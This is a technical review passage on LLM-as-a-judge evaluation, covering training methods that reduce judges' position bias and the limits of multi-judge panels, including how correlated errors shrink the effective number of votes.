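Training can make a judge less sensitive to order without extra calls at judging time. The early method was swap augmentation, which Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) used in *JudgeLM* to train judges with 7 to 33 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored pairs of answers to 100,000 questions. The researchers then copied training examples and swapped the two answers along with their scores, so the training data included the same verdict in both orders. They report over 90% agreement with GPT-4.

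Swap augmentation copies GPT-4's verdict to the swapped order instead of running GPT-4 again. If the original verdict depended on order, the trained judge learns to repeat it in both orders, even when it is wrong. Results for two other judges in the same study show that a more consistent judge can be less accurate. PandaLM-7B kept its verdict after a swap on 74.8% of pairs, compared with 68.9% for GPT-3.5, but it agreed with GPT-4 on 68.6%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-3.5.

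In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with reinforcement learning to reason about two answers and choose the better one. Each training batch contained every pair in both orders, and the consistency reward was 1 only if the judge chose the better answer in both orders.

This reward discourages relying on position because both verdicts must be right to earn it. If each verdict earned its own reward, a judge that always chose the first answer would be right half the time, as often as one that guessed. Under this reward, always choosing the first answer earns nothing, while guessing earns the reward a quarter of the time. A judge that consistently picks the worse answer also earns nothing.

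The table gives the share of pairs that each judge got right in both orders. FollowBenchEval tests whether answers obey several instructions at once. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge that learned from the same training pairs by a different method.

| Judge | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| J1, 8B | 42.0% | 48.3% |
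| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 56.6% | 65.4% |
| J1, 70B | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9% | 71.7% |

J1 improved on its starting models by 10 to 18 points. These gains combine fewer flips with better judgement, since either would raise the score. At 70 billion parameters, EvalPlanner had already achieved most of the improvement without J1's reward. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, beat both without special training as a judge.

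Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea beyond judging in *Towards Order Fairness*. They warn that training on reordered examples often reduces accuracy and can make a model's answers "consistent yet incorrect". Their method, DGAO, compares a model's outputs within one order and across orders. It rewards outputs that are correct and stable, and penalises those that are wrong or change with the order. They report better accuracy and stability on mathematics, classification and questions answered from retrieved documents. They describe this as the first use of reinforcement learning to reduce order sensitivity, though J1 had used it in judges a year earlier.

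### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

J1 offers the best evidence that training can help judges on unfamiliar material. It trained them on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. About 17,000 pairs started from real chat requests, with the worse answer written for an altered version of the request. The other 5,000 each contained a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The trained judges improved on FollowBenchEval, which resembles neither type of training data.

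The 70-billion-parameter model improved much less at predicting human preferences. In another benchmark, which used a single random order, its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on answers that a program or answer key could check, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena. The smaller model gained about four points on both. Learning to recognise a wrong solution, or an answer to a different question, may not teach a strong judge much about which of two reasonable answers people will prefer.

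A trained judge can also do badly when the format changes. Zhu and colleagues found this when judges were trained without reference answers and then given one, or the reverse. They fixed it by mixing both kinds of example in training.

DGAO's results come from tasks with correct answers, so they can't show whether it would make a judge of open-ended writing more consistent. Each of J1's training pairs has a better and a worse answer, so training never rewards the judge for recognising that two answers are equally good. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how often it would change its verdict when two nearly equal answers are swapped, which is where order has the most influence.

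## Do panels of several judges help?

A developer can use several judges instead of correcting one, and combine their verdicts by majority vote or by averaging their scores. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) built a panel from three small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Together they cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo. On difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, the panel's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.92 with the Arena's own ranking, compared with 0.88 for the panel's best member and 0.82 for GPT-4.

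Verga and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce self-preference. GPT-4, for example, ranked another version of GPT-4 second, though Arena voters ranked it fourth. The experiment didn't test whether a panel reduces position bias, because every judge saw the Arena pairs in both orders.

### Which errors a vote can cancel

Voting works best when the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 90% of the time. This result, the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, requires each judge to be right more than half the time.

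Opposite biases can also offset each other. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A on 76% of two-option questions and a small Qwen model chose it on 21%, for an average of 49%. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and each tended to rate either too high or too low. Averaging the ratings of three different models cut the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%. This is close to the cut of about 42% expected if the three models' errors were unrelated and scattered evenly around zero.

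A majority vote does not remove a bias that all the judges share, and can even strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues compared three judges, all of which favoured the second answer. The judges' estimated bonuses for that position imply that, leaving ties aside, they would choose the second of two equally good answers 55%, 76% and 99% of the time. If the rest of the variation in their verdicts were independent, a majority vote would choose it 89% of the time, compared with an average of 77% for the individual judges.

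Judges often share the same biases. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested 12 judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders. On average, they chose whichever answer came first both times on 15.0% of pairs, and whichever came second both times on 4.2%. Ten of the 12 chose the longer answer more often than people did on the same pairs. The average difference was 9.1 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and it disappeared when the lengths were similar. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that majority voting didn't correct judges' shared tendency to accept wrong answers.

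Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found both kinds of bias in one panel of judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Each judge gave its own family's answers 3 to 8 percentage points more support than the other judges did. A balanced panel can offset this, because each judge favours a different family. But the judges also gave 77.8% of their verdicts to the first answer, and 55.4% of their verdicts changed winner when the order of the answers was swapped. Both figures can hold only if, in nearly every case where the winner changed, the judge picked whichever answer came first, so adding up the votes would not have cancelled the effect of order.

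### The effective number of votes

Most panels fall somewhere between independent judges and copies of one judge. Suppose that each judge's errors have the same variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average of n votes then has a variance of

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent votes has a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

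effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.05 |

However many judges a developer adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

The formula measures variation, not accuracy. If one judge always picks the first answer and another always picks the second, their errors on pairs in random order have a correlation of −1. The formula then gives an infinite number of votes, although neither judge's choices depend on the quality of the answers.

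### Nine judges, then 32

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula from survey statistics to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every item it got wrong and a 0 for every item it got right. The r in the formula is the correlation between two judges' records, averaged over all 36 pairs of judges.

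The main tests used natural language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. Another test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

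| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy expected from nine independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

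The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. A developer without correct labels wouldn't know which judge was best, so a panel can be reasonable protection against choosing a bad one. But agreement among the judges is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it would be if they were independent. When all nine judges chose the same label on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

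Adding more judges to a panel helped little. On MNLI, an average group of five was worth 1.96 independent votes, and adding the other four raised this by only 0.22. Removing any one of six judges slightly improved the panel's accuracy. Choosing judges from different companies wasn't enough to make them independent, since the average correlation was 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within a family.

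Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and didn't change its scores on the other three benchmarks. A method that estimates each judge's typical mistakes without using correct labels gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 on MNLI. Giving less weight to judges whose errors overlapped raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. *Beyond Majority Voting* reports that its methods consistently outperformed a simple majority, so better weighting may help on other tasks.

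A larger panel of newer models did no better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three inference tasks. By Kohli's formula, the panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes. These figures imply average correlations between 0.43 and 0.49, higher than in Kohli's panel.

Replacing panel members helped more than adding new ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members with judges whose errors overlapped less with the others'. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the new judges were individually less accurate. The gain may be smaller on new material, because they chose and tested the panels on the same items.

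None of these numbers measures how much a panel reduces position or length bias. MNLI and SNLI have no competing answers to order, and the correlation covers every kind of mistake. Judges could misunderstand the same sentences but favour opposite positions, or misunderstand different sentences but favour the same position. The RewardBench test is closer to ordinary judging, and all nine judges in it favoured the answer labelled A, despite being instructed not to. This shared bias would make their errors coincide, so it may explain part of the 0.44 correlation.

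### Several votes from one model

Asking one judge several times is easier than running several models, but the errors are even more correlated. Yang and colleagues collected repeated verdicts from the same judge with output randomness turned up. On LLMBar, the error correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Five votes from a Qwen3 judge are therefore equivalent to little more than one independent vote, and five from a MiniMax judge to about 1.3 or 1.4.

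The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The total gain is about eight pairs out of 419, which could be chance. If the votes had been independent, accuracy would have fallen to 43% with a majority of five, because this judge was right less than half the time with one vote.

Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent. For the repeated votes on LLMBar, a prediction that assumed independence missed the jury's actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, compared with 0.8 points for one that used the measured correlation.

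Repetition can make position bias worse if every vote uses the same order, because voting removes random variation that partly hides the effect of order. The judge described earlier chooses the better answer 79% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. If its verdicts vary independently between runs, the majority of five will choose the better answer 93% of the time when it comes first and 36% when it comes second. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the majority of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions.

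### A jury chosen for opposite biases

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried to choose judges whose biases would offset each other. They formed three majority-vote juries from the 11 judges in their safety tests. One contained the larger models from each family, and another contained the smaller ones. The third, which they called the "strong" jury, contained Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Command R Plus. Llama and Claude agreed well with people and favoured opposite positions by similar amounts, 18 and 16 points. The researchers added Command R Plus because most irrelevant changes barely affected it.

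The strong jury was the most robust of the three, both on altered copies and on answers from two models. Order and apologies still affected its verdicts, and the members' individual results suggest why. Command R Plus favoured the first position by 13 points, so two of the three jurors leaned the same way. On the altered copies, Llama and Claude both strongly preferred the version with an apology, and two votes make a majority. Command R, the only one of the 11 judges that clearly marked apologies down, wasn't on the jury.

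The comparison probably makes the strong jury look better than it is, because the researchers selected its members using the same tests they used to evaluate it. They selected for robustness as well as for opposite biases, so the experiment doesn't show how much balancing the biases helped. Agreement with people barely differed, at 71% for the jury of large models and 70% for the other two. Llama 3 70B alone also reached 71%.

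### More judges or both orders?

If a developer can make only two calls per pair and position bias is the main concern, swapping the answers and calling the same judge again is more useful than adding a second judge. Two judges that see the same order cancel position bias only if they favour opposite positions by similar amounts. A second judge is more useful against a preference for longer answers, apologies or answers from the judge's own model family, provided that the two judges don't share that preference.

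Two judges can also see the answers in different orders. Suppose they agree that answer A leads by d in log-odds, and their bonuses for the first position are b₁ and b₂. If both see A first, their average log-odds are d + (b₁ + b₂)/2. If only the first judge sees A first, the average is d + (b₁ − b₂)/2. Using different orders therefore reduces the remaining bias when b₁ and b₂ have the same sign, and increases it when they have opposite signs. Zhang and colleagues estimate the bonus at −1.14 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the pair's remaining bias would have a magnitude of 0.68 with the same order and 0.46 with different orders. Running both judges in both orders would remove this bias but take four calls.

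However, asking the same judge again with the options in a different order doesn't give a second independent judgment. Li and colleagues replaced one judge's labels at a time with the labels it gave when the options were in a different order. If the changes in labels had been independent, the overlap between the judges' errors should have fallen each time, but it rose in 37 of 91 cases.

Pointwise scoring has no pair to swap, so the developer only has to decide how to divide the calls among the judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of spending five calls per MT-Bench question, using five judges to rank five models. When one judge scored five answers from each model, it disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51% of the time. When all five judges scored the same answer, the rate was 27%. When each judge scored a different answer in rotation,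 the rate fell to 20%, because this balanced strict and lenient judges while sampling more answers. These rates measure disagreement with the panel's own average, so they can't reveal a bias that all five judges share.

Before building a panel, a developer should test each candidate judge on swapped and padded pairs from the intended task. The direction of each bias matters as much as its size, because it determines whether the judges' biases will offset or reinforce one another. The developer then needs labelled pairs to measure each judge's accuracy and the correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli's estimate settled after 200 to 300 items. The better answer should come first in a random half of these pairs, so that a shared position bias isn't mistaken for accuracy.

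Recalculating the correlation after combining each judge's verdicts from both orders shows how much of the overlap came from position. The final step should compare the panel with its best member, with both using swaps and the same total number of calls. If the panel is no more accurate, the extra judges add cost without improving the verdicts.
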